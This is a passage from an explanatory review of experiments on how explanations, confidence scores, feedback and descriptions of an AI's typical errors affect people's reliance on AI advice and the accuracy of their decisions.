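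Explanations can also seem more helpful than they are when the AI is much more accurate than the people using it, because people then become more accurate even by following it blindly. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) noted that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone outperformed both the person and the best team. The paper therefore reported experiments on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants.

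This makes the test fairer, because someone who defers more often to an AI as accurate as they are, without knowing when it is right, gains as many correct answers as they lose on average. An explanation can then improve accuracy only by helping people choose when to defer.

In these experiments, people and the AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

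### When the AI is often wrong

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied a much less accurate AI. In March 2025, they asked 200 online participants to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The underlying model was right 98% of the time, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that it was wrong on half of these cars. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's recommendation and gave a final answer, without learning whether they were right. About half also saw a feature attribution for each recommendation.

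Over the twelve cars, people switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one an average of 0.995 times, and from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one an average of 0.600 times. The AI's advice therefore reduced the number of correct decisions by about 0.4 per person.

Matschak and colleagues concluded that explanations have two opposing effects on overreliance. People who saw the feature attributions found the AI more transparent. People who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more switches to wrong answers. But among people with similar levels of trust and similar views of who was responsible, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer of these switches.

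The evidence that the explanations caused harm is much weaker than this account suggests. Seeing the explanations correlated only weakly with the number of switches to wrong answers (0.105) and with trust in the AI's competence (0.097). With 200 people, correlations this small could easily be due to chance. The stronger relationships are between people's questionnaire answers and their behaviour, and the researchers did not assign those answers at random. People also answered the questionnaire after the twelve cars, so someone might have called the AI competent because they had just followed it several times.

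A hiring task gives stronger evidence of harm. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 German-speaking participants read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. The data are from 2022. Participants saw a suitability score for each applicant, supposedly from an algorithm, and then gave their own score from 0 to 100. Three of the algorithm's scores were accurate, and the other three were 40% too low. The standard for accuracy, the average judgement of six graduate students in organisational psychology, was fairly weak.

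Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five qualifications had affected the score. The researchers drew these charts by hand and gave the inaccurate scores charts with matching errors. One applicant had above-average grades and fluent English, but the chart showed both lowering the score, the grades strongly. A participant who compared the chart with the CV could see that something was wrong. In theory, this is one of the best cases for a mechanism-focused explanation, like the chart that exposed the wrong figure for the baker's debts.

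The researchers had predicted that the charts would expose the algorithm's errors, but the charts had the opposite effect. Participants' own scores differed from the algorithm's accurate scores by about 15 points on average and from its inaccurate ones by about 27, so they did notice that something was wrong. But people who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who didn't (p = 0.003). For accurate scores, the charts made no significant difference. The reversal was found in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

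Seeing the charts was almost uncorrelated with how much people trusted the algorithm or how competent they thought it was (−0.04 for both). The charts did make people feel they understood it better, raising their rating from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale. But people who saw them also followed the algorithm's errors more closely, a problem that would not have been visible in a trust questionnaire. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that having an explanation may make a system seem more credible, whatever the explanation contains. Participants gave no score of their own before seeing the algorithm's, so the study can't show how far each person moved towards it.

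### Participants, models and missing comparisons

Most of these experiments used people with no special knowledge of the task, which may have made the explanations less useful. The loan officer could spot the weakness behind the credit-history chart only because she already knew about new businesses. Someone paid $2.50 to estimate Manhattan apartment prices may have no comparable knowledge. The hiring study is a partial exception, since 88 of its 218 participants said they had experience selecting applicants. Accounting for this experience did not change the main results, but the study did not test professional recruiters at work.

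The type of task may matter too. Alufaisan and colleagues pointed to two earlier experiments in which explanations did improve decisions, one about the fat content of food in photographs and one about spotting fake hotel reviews. They suggested that explanations may help only when people can judge the material intuitively. Other experiments have also found explanations that reduce overreliance.

The models were mostly simple, and the sessions were short. The apartment experiments used linear regressions, the income task used a small neural network, and the car task used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The two papers from 2026 add evidence about how people respond to charts of this kind, but neither tested reasons written by a language model.

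The most important gap is that few experiments of this kind include a group that receives output-focused information instead of an explanation. Many gave every participant some of this information. All the participants in the apartment experiments saw real prices during practice, and those in Alufaisan and colleagues' study learned the right answer after every decision. These results show that a formula or a rule adds little for people who already have some feedback, but not whether a description of the AI's typical errors would have helped more. Only a few researchers have directly compared an interpretable model with outcome feedback.

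The message about unusual apartments comes closest to such a description. Among people with a clear model, it lowered the average estimate for the 726-square-foot apartment by $160,000. But it described the apartment, not the model's record, and the researchers already knew where the model would fail when they wrote it. An organisation would have to find out where its own model fails before it could give its staff a similar warning.

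## Experiments that tell people when the AI is likely to be wrong

A behaviour description gives more information than the message about unusual apartments, because it reports the AI's record on a whole group of cases. In 2023, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether such descriptions improve decisions.

### Hotel reviews, satellite images and birds

The researchers recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each person one of three tasks. Some judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. Others sorted satellite images into ten classes, and the rest identified birds from ten species. Within each task, one group worked alone, a second saw an AI's answer, and a third saw the answer with descriptions of the AI's behaviour. Each of the nine groups had 25 people before the researchers excluded 16 of the 225 for failing an attention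 check or scoring below 10%.

The researchers made up the AI's answers to control its mistakes. Each participant saw 30 cases. The AI was nearly always right on 20 of them and usually wrong on two groups of five.

| Cases | AI's correct answers | Reviews | Satellite images | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19 of 20 | All kinds | All kinds | All kinds |
| First weak group | 2 of 5 | Under 50 words | Clouds and glaciers | Cactus wrens and house wrens |
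| Second weak group | 1 of 5 | More than three exclamation marks | Meadows and golf courses | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

The descriptions appeared only on the ten weak cases. For reviews, they gave the AI's accuracy on that type of review, such as 20%. For images and birds, they stated how often the AI confuses the two classes.

Cabrera and colleagues followed three principles in writing their descriptions. Descriptions should be actionable, as discussed earlier, and simple, because too much detail can stop people from noticing errors, as in the apartment experiments. They should also be significant, meaning limited to common or costly failures, because people start to ignore warnings that appear all the time. A bank that followed these principles would warn its loan officers about the newly self-employed, but not about every small dip in accuracy.

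Describing a model's known weakness can help people work with the model until developers fix the weakness. Cabrera and colleagues argue that fixing one failure in a modern model often causes others, and that the extra training data can be expensive or hard to find.

### What the descriptions changed

On reviews, people with descriptions were more accurate than people working alone by 6 to 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval). On birds, they were more accurate than people working alone by 0 to 16 points (p = 0.048), and more accurate on average than the AI. On satellite images, the three groups did not differ significantly. People working alone already got about 90% of the images right, so an AI that was right 73% of the time could do little to help them.

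In each of the three tasks, the group with descriptions was not significantly more accurate overall than the group that saw only the AI's answers. For an organisation that already uses an AI and is deciding whether to add descriptions, this is the most important comparison.

The best evidence that the descriptions help comes from the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, so they seem to have accepted wrong answers about birds they could have told apart. People who also saw the description did significantly better than those who saw only the answers, so the description apparently prevented the harm from the AI's bad advice.

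A description can help people override the AI's known errors. Cabrera and colleagues also found a benefit they had not expected. In every task, people with descriptions relied more on the AI in the ordinary cases, where it was right 95% of the time. The researchers' explanation is that an AI seems more dependable when people know where it makes errors. The practical benefit could be large. In the earlier example of 100 loans, the officer gained 8 correct decisions by overriding the AI on the 20 weak cases, but someone who had been ignoring the AI would gain 20 by following it on the 80 strong ones.

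The evidence for this second effect is weaker than Cabrera and colleagues suggest by calling it the more consistent of the two. They found that both groups with an AI beat the unaided group on the ordinary cases, but reported no significant difference between the two AI groups.

The descriptions did not help people with the groups of reviews where the AI was weak. Unaided people were right only 56% of the time on this task, so even when they learned that the AI was probably wrong, they had no good answer of their own. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that these descriptions were not actionable enough. But a review has only two possible labels, so if the AI is right on about 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks, the opposite answer is right on about 80%. People evidently did not make this inference, or did not trust it. The bird descriptions required less reasoning, because they identified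 the two species that the AI mixed up, and people could then look at the picture again. Suggesting an alternative answer might have helped with the reviews, and Cabrera and colleagues list this among the variations for future experiments.

The descriptions made no significant difference to how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or how likely they were to use it again.

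People with descriptions also became more accurate as they went along, by about 0.6 percentage points per case on reviews and 0.3 on birds. This exploratory analysis suggests that people may need some practice to use a description well.

The experiment has several weaknesses. The woodpecker result comes from groups of 25 people or fewer, each of whom saw five woodpecker pictures. The researchers also told everyone with an AI that it was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 22 of the 30 cases (73%). Both groups with an AI heard the same false figure, which Cabrera and colleagues say should keep the comparison fair. But the descriptions partly corrected that figure for one group, so some of their benefit may have come from undoing a false impression. Finally, no group received a mechanism-focused explanation, so the results can't show whether descriptions work better than such explanations.

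### Finding the rules and teaching them

Cabrera and colleagues chose their AI's weak cases themselves, but with a real system someone has to find them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated this search and then taught people the results. One of their tasks was to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. The method has four steps:

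1. **Record what people do now.** In the traffic-light task, 25 people judged photographs with and without the AI. The researchers recorded whether people were right on their own and when they chose to use the AI's answer.
2. **Search for regions where people's habits cost them accuracy.** A program converts each photograph into a list of numbers, so that similar photographs have similar numbers. It then looks for clusters where people would do better by using the AI more, or by ignoring it more, and attaches that rule to the cluster.
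3. **Describe each region in words.** A language model, GPT-3.5, writes a description from 15 examples inside the region and 5 outside it. The program finds the outside example that fits the description best and the inside example that fits it worst, and the language model revises the description to deal with both. In one case, the description began as highways at night in any weather. After two revisions, it also specified that the highway was uncongested.
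4. **Teach the regions as short lessons.** The learner judges one example with the AI's answer in view and finds out who was right. Only then does the learner see the rule, the description, more examples, and how accurate people and the AI are in that region. Learners repeat any lessons they got wrong.

The second step applies the theory about the value of information by searching only for facts that would change whose answer people use.

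About 50 people in each group then judged 20 photographs. In a second experiment, people answered 15 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. They saw answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5. The table shows average accuracy.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
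| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With the AI and rules on the screen, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With the AI and rules on the screen, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With the AI, after practice with feedback but no rules | 80.4% | Not tested |

In the traffic light task, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points compared with using the AI without them (p = 0.042 after correcting for multiple comparisons). All participants had already read a card describing the AI's overall accuracy and the groups of cases where it did unusually well or badly, so the lessons helped beyond what the card provided.

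It is less clear how much of the gain came from the rules. The group that got only practice with feedback was 3.2 points more accurate than the group with no training, a difference that was not significant. But the paper doesn't report a direct test of the lessons against practice alone, and a different algorithm chose the practice group's examples.

On the exam questions, the lessons made no difference. People who saw the rules on the screen without taking the lessons were about five points less accurate than people who had the AI but no rules, and took about six seconds longer per question. The drop in accuracy had a p-value of 0.10 after correction, so it may be due to chance. On traffic lights, showing the rules without the lessons produced a gain that was not significant. These results are only weak evidence that rules are unsafe without practice.

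Poor rules may have been part of the problem. One rule that people saw in the exam task listed various topics on which the AI was often wrong, including algebra, biology, public relations and statistics. Such a rule is neither simple nor easy to apply to a particular question. Mozannar and colleagues themselves blamed the language model's convincing explanations and the 20-point gap in accuracy between the AI and unaided people.

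### Teaching people where a language model fails

Two years later, *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) examined three possible reasons why the lessons had failed with a language model: the model's errors might have no pattern worth teaching, the algorithm might have described the patterns badly, or the experiment might have measured the wrong thing.

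To decide whether a pattern is worth teaching, they calculated two numbers for each group of questions:

coverage = the model's errors in the group / all of the model's errors

error ratio = the model's errors in the group / its correct answers in the group

In the loan example, the AI is wrong on 14 of the 20 newly self-employed applicants and on 4 of the other 80. The newly self-employed have a coverage of 14/18, or 78%, and an error ratio of 14/6, or 2.3, so a warning about them would be worth giving. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, so the model must get at least one in three of a group's questions wrong.

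Such patterns did exist. On a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five groups above the threshold, which together contained 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had only one, with 11.2% of its errors, so someone who learned that pattern perfectly would still have no warning of nearly 90% of the model's errors. Both models are old by 2026 standards. If better models also make more scattered mistakes, there may be less to teach people about them, at least on questions like these.

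The descriptions were a bigger problem. The researchers scored how closely automatically written descriptions matched the known patterns, on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Descriptions from Mozannar and colleagues' method did not average above 3.25 for any combination of model and questions. Descriptions produced by simply giving GPT-4o the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often scored close to 4.

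To test the third reason, Stringham and colleagues repeated the exam experiment with 20 people and the original descriptions. This time they asked people whether they would use the AI for each question, and compared the replies with whether the AI was right. After the teaching, 18 of the 20 people predicted the AI's failures better than before, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

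This result is encouraging but far from conclusive. There was no control group, and people judged the same 20 questions before and after the teaching, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried online workers in a pilot study, but could trust only two out of six to have understood the task.

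The teaching also made people worse at predicting the AI's failures on some subjects. Their accuracy rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. People seem to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. The loan officer would make a similar mistake if she overrode the AI on every small business because she had heard that it was weak on new ones.

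Predicting the AI's errors is also only part of making a better decision. A person who correctly expects the AI to fail on a statistics question may be unable to answer it either. Stringham and colleagues therefore argue that final accuracy can fail to show that people have learned when the AI is likely to be wrong. That is a good reason to measure both this learning and final accuracy, but a bank would still care mainly about the final decisions. Stringham and colleagues don't settle what to tell people who know they shouldn't use the AI but can't do the task themselves.

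### Choosing among AIs of different quality

A plain accuracy figure can be useful when people choose among several systems. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) asked 330 online participants to make 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews. Each time, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AIs. Good AIs were right about 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten AIs were bad.

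Some participants saw no information about the AIs. Others saw an accuracy label for each one, but the labels were imperfect, and a third of the bad AIs had a high score. The labels did not significantly change how often people used an AI, but they made people much less likely to pick a bad one. People with labels earned the equivalent of 1.2 more correct answers per ten decisions when three of the ten AIs were bad, and 0.8 more when six were bad. The gain was not significant when nine were bad, because three of the four AIs with a high score were then bad and the labels did little to help people avoid them.

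Another 30 people could delegate decisions to one good AI or nine bad ones, but they also saw each AI's data quality, which identified the good one with certainty. They rarely chose a bad AI, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. As a result, they got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than if they had always used the good AI. Earlier studies had found that people get only 50% to 60% of such decisions right on their own.

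Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, preferred to stay in control, or still distrusted the AI. People also couldn't learn their own accuracy from the labels. They found out after each decision whether it was right, but 30 decisions over three tasks give at best a rough idea of someone's accuracy.

### Learning an AI's errors from experience

People can also discover an AI's weaknesses by working with it. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) had 60 people do a fast-paced surveillance exercise with an AI teammate. Beforehand, some read documentation about the AI, some trained with it, and some had no preparation. The most valuable information included how the AI made decisions and where it was stronger or weaker than the person. People who trained with the AI worked out much of this for themselves and were more willing to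 experiment, but they said they understood its internal processes less well. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with training.

How well people learn from experience depends partly on the pattern of the AI's errors. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) describes experiments from 2019 that studied this with a computer game. Players decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. They could accept the recommendation of an AI called Marvin, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its advice would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). The correct labels were random, so players could not get better at spotting defects and could make money only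 by learning when Marvin was wrong.

Marvin's errors followed a rule, such as failing on every small circle. An AI's error boundary is the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. One player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and finally realised that colour didn't matter. The player made most of their mistakes in the first 45 of 100 rounds.

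Players earned more when the rule for Marvin's errors was simple. They did worse if Marvin failed on two unrelated kinds of object instead of one, or if the objects had more visible features. They also learned more slowly when Marvin was wrong on only 70% or 85% of the objects covered by the rule, and never on others. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of those objects and 15% of all the others, players hardly learned at all, and the share making the best choice stayed close to half.

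Many real systems resemble this last version. The AI in the loan example fails on 70% of the newly self-employed and 5% of everyone else, so an officer may struggle to see the pattern in her own cases. This strengthens the case for having an analyst look for such patterns instead. The game may even overstate how easily people learn them, because Bansal dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players in each group to remove people who weren't trying, and some of those players may have tried and failed.

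More recent studies also find that people learn from experience, but slowly. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people use an AI that drew diagrams with errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and those who saw more errors used it less. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people adjust their opinion of an AI too little after both its successes and its failures, and recommends showing them a running tally of both. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), users' mental models of a translation system improved with experience and were better among those who knew more of the source language, perhaps because someone who can't recognise a bad translation has less to learn from.

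### When an update changes the errors

A user's mental model of an AI can go out of date when developers update it. Bansal gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust an AI's predictions about elderly patients. The developers replace the AI with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor, who still trusts those predictions, will now follow bad advice that the old version would not have given.

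Bansal tested this in the assembly-line game by raising Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. For some players, the update only removed errors. For example, Marvin might have failed on all blue squares before and only on small blue squares afterwards. These players' earnings improved. For others, the update also introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. Their earnings fell below the level expected without any update, and they had to learn the pattern again. (Bansal estimated that level from an earlier experiment instead of running a separate group.)

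Updates like this can easily happen by accident. Bansal defines the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right:

compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right

In one test, a simple model that predicted loan defaults was trained on 200 examples, and its replacement was trained on 5,000. The replacement was more accurate overall, but its compatibility was only 0.66, meaning it was wrong on about a third of the cases the old model had got right. These included some where a loan officer might have learned to trust the old model.

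Developers can reduce the problem during training. A model normally learns by minimising a penalty for its errors. Bansal's method adds an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old model got right:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + *λ* × penalty on cases the old model got right

A larger *λ* makes the new model keep more of the old one's correct answers. In tests on data about loans, reoffending and hospital deaths, developers could make the new model somewhat more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but making it highly compatible reduced its accuracy.

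The other option is to tell people what has changed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) warns that users who can't see how an update has altered a system take longer to correct their mental models and may make avoidable mistakes in the meantime. According to earlier research summarised in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, and even a simple notice that the model has changed can help repair trust after failures. A notice alone wouldn't tell the loan officer which applications to check. Cabrera and colleagues suggest issuing new behaviour descriptions with each update, so she would learn, for instance, that the AI now does well on the newly self-employed but has become unreliable on restaurants.

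## Experiments that test both kinds of information together

Most of the experiments described so far tested one kind of information at a time. To learn which kind a bank should choose, researchers have to test both on the same task with the same AI. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments that did this, with 800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk and 711 from Prolific, a similar marketplace.

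### Predicting second dates

Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They saw both people's age and race, how the two had rated each other on qualities such as attractiveness and sincerity, and how similar their interests were. They judged twelve couples alone, the first two for practice, then saw an AI's prediction for each of the same couples and could revise their estimates. The AI classified about 79% of couples correctly in tests and was more accurate than the participants on average, so relying on it more should have helped them.

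The researchers randomly assigned people to six groups. Two groups saw only the AI's prediction, two also saw a bar chart of the facts that mattered most to the model in general (a global feature attribution), and two instead saw the prediction with a chart of the facts that mattered for the couple on the screen (a local feature attribution). One group in each pair also got outcome feedback: after each revised estimate, they were told whether the couple had gone on a second date. This feedback could only help them with later couples.

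Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by the weight of advice, which they call behavioural trust. The table shows how many standard deviations each kind of information changed reliance and error by, compared with seeing the AI's prediction alone. The estimates are the midpoints of the published 95% confidence intervals, which are in brackets.

| Information added | Reliance, first experiment | Reliance, second experiment | Error, first experiment | Error, second experiment |
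|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | +0.30 (0.16 to 0.44) | +0.27 (0.10 to 0.44) | −0.16 (−0.27 to −0.06) | −0.05 (−0.17 to 0.06) |
| Global chart | +0.15 (0.01 to 0.29) | +0.09 (−0.08 to 0.26) | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.04) | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.12) |
| Local chart | +0.13 (−0.004 to 0.27) | +0.14 (−0.03 to 0.30) | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | +0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) |

Feedback clearly increased reliance in both experiments. The only chart with a significant effect was the global chart in the first experiment, and that result depended on leaving out cases where a person's first estimate was within 15 percentage points of the AI's. The researchers had planned a cut-off of 5 points. With that cut-off, feedback still increased reliance in both experiments, but the global chart had no significant effect in either. Giving people a chart and feedback together had no effect beyond what each did separately.

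The charts may have increased reliance slightly. All four estimates of their effect are positive, and some analyses of the two experiments combined found a small, statistically significant increase. The published tests compare feedback with no feedback and charts with no charts, but they don't compare feedback with charts directly, and the intervals overlap.

Neither chart made people significantly more accurate, although nearly everyone said the AI was easy to understand. Feedback made people significantly more accurate in the first experiment but not in the second.

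### Why reliance rose more than accuracy

Ahn and colleagues looked for an explanation in unplanned analyses and found that feedback made people's revisions more extreme. If someone first puts a couple's chance at 40%, the AI predicts 60%, and the person then goes to 80%, they have overshot the advice, and their weight of advice is 2. People overshot the AI's advice in 21.3% of cases with feedback, compared with 8.5% without it. They also moved away from the advice more often with feedback, in 6.6% of cases compared with 3.2%.

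Overshooting raises the average weight of advice, so it looks like greater reliance, but the person has gone further than the AI recommends. People with feedback made more very small errors and more very large ones, and the large errors cancelled part of the gain.

People seem to have sometimes moved away from the advice in reaction to a bad experience. If following the AI had left a person further from the truth than their first guess, they relied on it less for the next couple of guesses, and their next error tended to be larger. People without feedback showed no such drop, since they couldn't know when the advice had hurt them.

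This reaction is understandable but mistaken, because a single outcome is poor evidence of how good a forecast was. If an AI correctly gives each of ten couples a 70% chance of meeting again, about three couples still won't. A loan officer who stops listening to the AI after one unexpected default makes the same mistake.

The way the researchers measured accuracy also matters. They used the absolute error, which is the distance between the estimate and the outcome (1 for a second date, 0 for none). This measure rewards extreme answers. Suppose a couple's true chance of a second date is 70%:

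- Someone who says 70% has an expected absolute error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.
- Someone who says 100% has an expected absolute error of 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, although this estimate is worse.

Squared error reverses the order, since an honest answer of 70% has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while an exaggerated answer of 100% has 0.30. So when feedback makes people more extreme, absolute error can fall even if they have learned nothing about couples or about the AI. This may also be why, in the study, moderate overshooting was associated with lower absolute error, and only large overshoots and moves away from the advice did harm.

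As a check, Ahn and colleagues reported squared error. Feedback had no significant effect on it in either experiment, and the effect in the combined data was close to zero (p = 0.92). Participants' bonuses were based on squared error, so there is no sign that feedback helped people earn more. The researchers had originally planned to measure how well each person's estimates separated the couples who met again from those who didn't, but this measure proved unstable with only ten couples per person. On that measure, too, feedback helped in the first experiment but not in the combined data.

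The experiments therefore give good evidence that feedback changes how much people use an AI, but weak evidence that it improves their decisions. They also gave people unusually prompt and clear feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people can adjust their reliance on a language model to its accuracy within a few rounds if they learn the right answer each time. But such feedback may be the exception, according to the paper, since the results of financial, dietary or career advice can take a long time to appear.

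### A confidence score or a chart

A confidence score doesn't have this delay, because the model calculates it along with the prediction. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested confidence scores and feature attributions on the same task. Participants used data from the 1994 US census to judge whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They practised on 20 profiles and then judged 40 more. For each profile, they gave their own answer, saw what the AI offered, and chose whose answer to use. Everyone learned whether the answers were right.

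To include many cases in which the AI was unsure, the researchers drew equal numbers of profiles from five levels of AI confidence between 50% and 100%, which lowered the AI's accuracy to 75%. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own.

In the first experiment, half of the 72 participants saw the confidence score. It was worded as how often the model was right on similar people, such as 8 times out of 10, so it read much like a behaviour description. People who saw it switched to the AI's answer more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch slightly less often when it was below 60%. People who didn't see it switched about equally often at every confidence level. The score had the same effect on people who had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's answer.

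Zhang and colleagues call this better trust calibration, meaning that people rely on the AI more when it is more likely to be right. But, as the simple rule for following an AI predicts, the final decisions did not become significantly more accurate. The AI was more accurate than the participants at every level of confidence, even the lowest, so people who learned that it was unsure had no better answer of their own. When it was confident, people's own answers rarely differed from the AI's, so the extra switching changed few decisions.

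Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage over the model. They trained a second model without marital status, the most useful fact, and told these participants that they could see marital status but the model couldn't. The second model was still right 83% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for the full model, so knowing marital status gave participants little advantage. It made no significant difference to how often they switched.

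The second experiment tested a chart showing how much each fact counted towards the prediction. People who saw the chart switched to the AI's prediction about as often as people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.66), and they did not switch more when the AI was more confident. Their final accuracy was no better. But only nine people saw the chart, and the researchers compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment instead of assigning everyone at random at the same time. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a useful effect.

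Participants who saw the chart instead of a number for the model's confidence could have worked out that confidence by adding up the bars for and against a high income, since a total near zero means that the model is unsure. The researchers suspect that people without training in machine learning didn't think of this. Participants may instead have checked whether the longest bar made sense. That bar often stood for marital status, which looked like a sensible reason whether the model was sure or not.

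### When everyone sees the AI's confidence

In other experiments, everyone sees the AI's confidence and only the explanation varies. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed the decisions of 242 people who had judged loan or job applications. Some had seen a local feature attribution, and others what the researchers call a model-centric explanation. In the hiring task, the model-centric explanation was a summary of how the model behaves overall. In the loan task, it was a short rule generated for the individual application, so only the hiring task compared local with global explanations.

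When the AI was right, its confidence was the strongest predictor of whether people were right too. The odds of a correct decision were 2.8 times as high when confidence was high. With a local explanation, they were 1.5 times as high as with the alternative. In percentages, the researchers' statistical model implies the following accuracy on cases the AI got right:

| AI's confidence | Model-centric explanation | Local explanation |
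|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% | 59% |
| High | 73% | 81% |

These figures cover only correct recommendations, so greater accuracy means only that people agreed with the AI more often. They also can't show whether displaying a confidence score helps, because everyone saw one. Confidence varied between applications, not between people, and applications that are easy for the model may also be easy for people.

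When the AI was wrong and unsure, the local explanations seemed to reduce overreliance among people who do not especially enjoy hard thinking and to increase it among people who do. This result comes from only 133 decisions and is barely significant (p = 0.041), so it is a poor basis for designing different screens for the two groups.

The loan data came from a larger experiment with 288 people, reported in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025). The experiment tested the effect of adding explanations to output-focused information. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its 83% accuracy in tests. Four more groups saw all this plus one type of explanation each: similar past applications, a feature attribution, a rule or a set of counterfactuals.

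Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The increases in accuracy with feature attributions (p = 0.035) and counterfactuals (p = 0.015) came closest to significance, but missed the threshold of 0.01 that the researchers set because they were running several tests. Their conclusion that counterfactuals improved accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

High confidence again had a large effect, multiplying the odds that people followed the AI by about 3.4. But the confidence score was misleading here. Each person judged eight applications in the main part of the study, and the AI was right on two of the four with high confidence and three of the four with low confidence. Someone who followed the AI when it was confident and overrode it when it wasn't would have got three of the eight right, compared with five for someone who always followed it. The scores,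 which ran from 9% to 85%, also weren't probabilities of being right, since a model with only a 9% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question should give the other answer. People's strong response to the confidence score is a good reason to check such scores against real outcomes before displaying them.

### Feature attributions and counterfactuals

Experiments that compare two explanations have also varied how well the AI performs. For *AI Trust*, De Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023) recruited 215 people to play an online game about mushrooms and analysed data from 211. Players decided whether to eat or avoid each of twelve mushrooms and learned after each decision whether it was good. They played once with an AI that was 96% accurate in tests and once with one that was 60% accurate. About a third saw feature attributions, a third saw counterfactuals, and the rest saw only the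 AI's recommendation.

The AI's performance affected trust more than the type of explanation did. On a scale from 0 to 7, trust averaged 5.34 for the good AI and 4.05 for the poor one. Average trust was 4.98 with feature attributions, 4.60 with counterfactuals and 4.50 without an explanation. Feature attributions raised trust about equally for both AIs, so the researchers warned that explanations can lead people to rely too much on a poor AI.

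But their data on what people did point the other way. The table shows how often players followed the AI's recommendation.

| What players saw | Good AI | Poor AI |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions | 93% | 75% |
| Counterfactuals | 84% | 81% |
| No explanation | 84% | 84% |

Players who saw feature attributions followed the good AI more than the other players did and the poor AI less, even though they reported more trust in both. The counterfactuals had no significant effect on trust or behaviour.

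This is one of the more encouraging results for feature attributions, but it doesn't show that they led to better decisions, because the study did not include accuracy among its outcomes. Following a poor AI less often helps only if people reject its wrong advice in particular. If players had ignored a random share of the poor AI's recommendations, following 75% of them would have given slightly fewer correct answers (55%) than following 84% (57%). Every player also got outcome feedback, so the study tested the charts only as an addition to it.

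Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) found better results for counterfactuals in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*. They asked 179 people to judge four loan applications with an AI that was right on two of them. Some people read that the AI was 96% accurate and others read 63%, although the model was the same. Each person made a decision, saw a feature attribution, a rule or a counterfactual, and then decided again.

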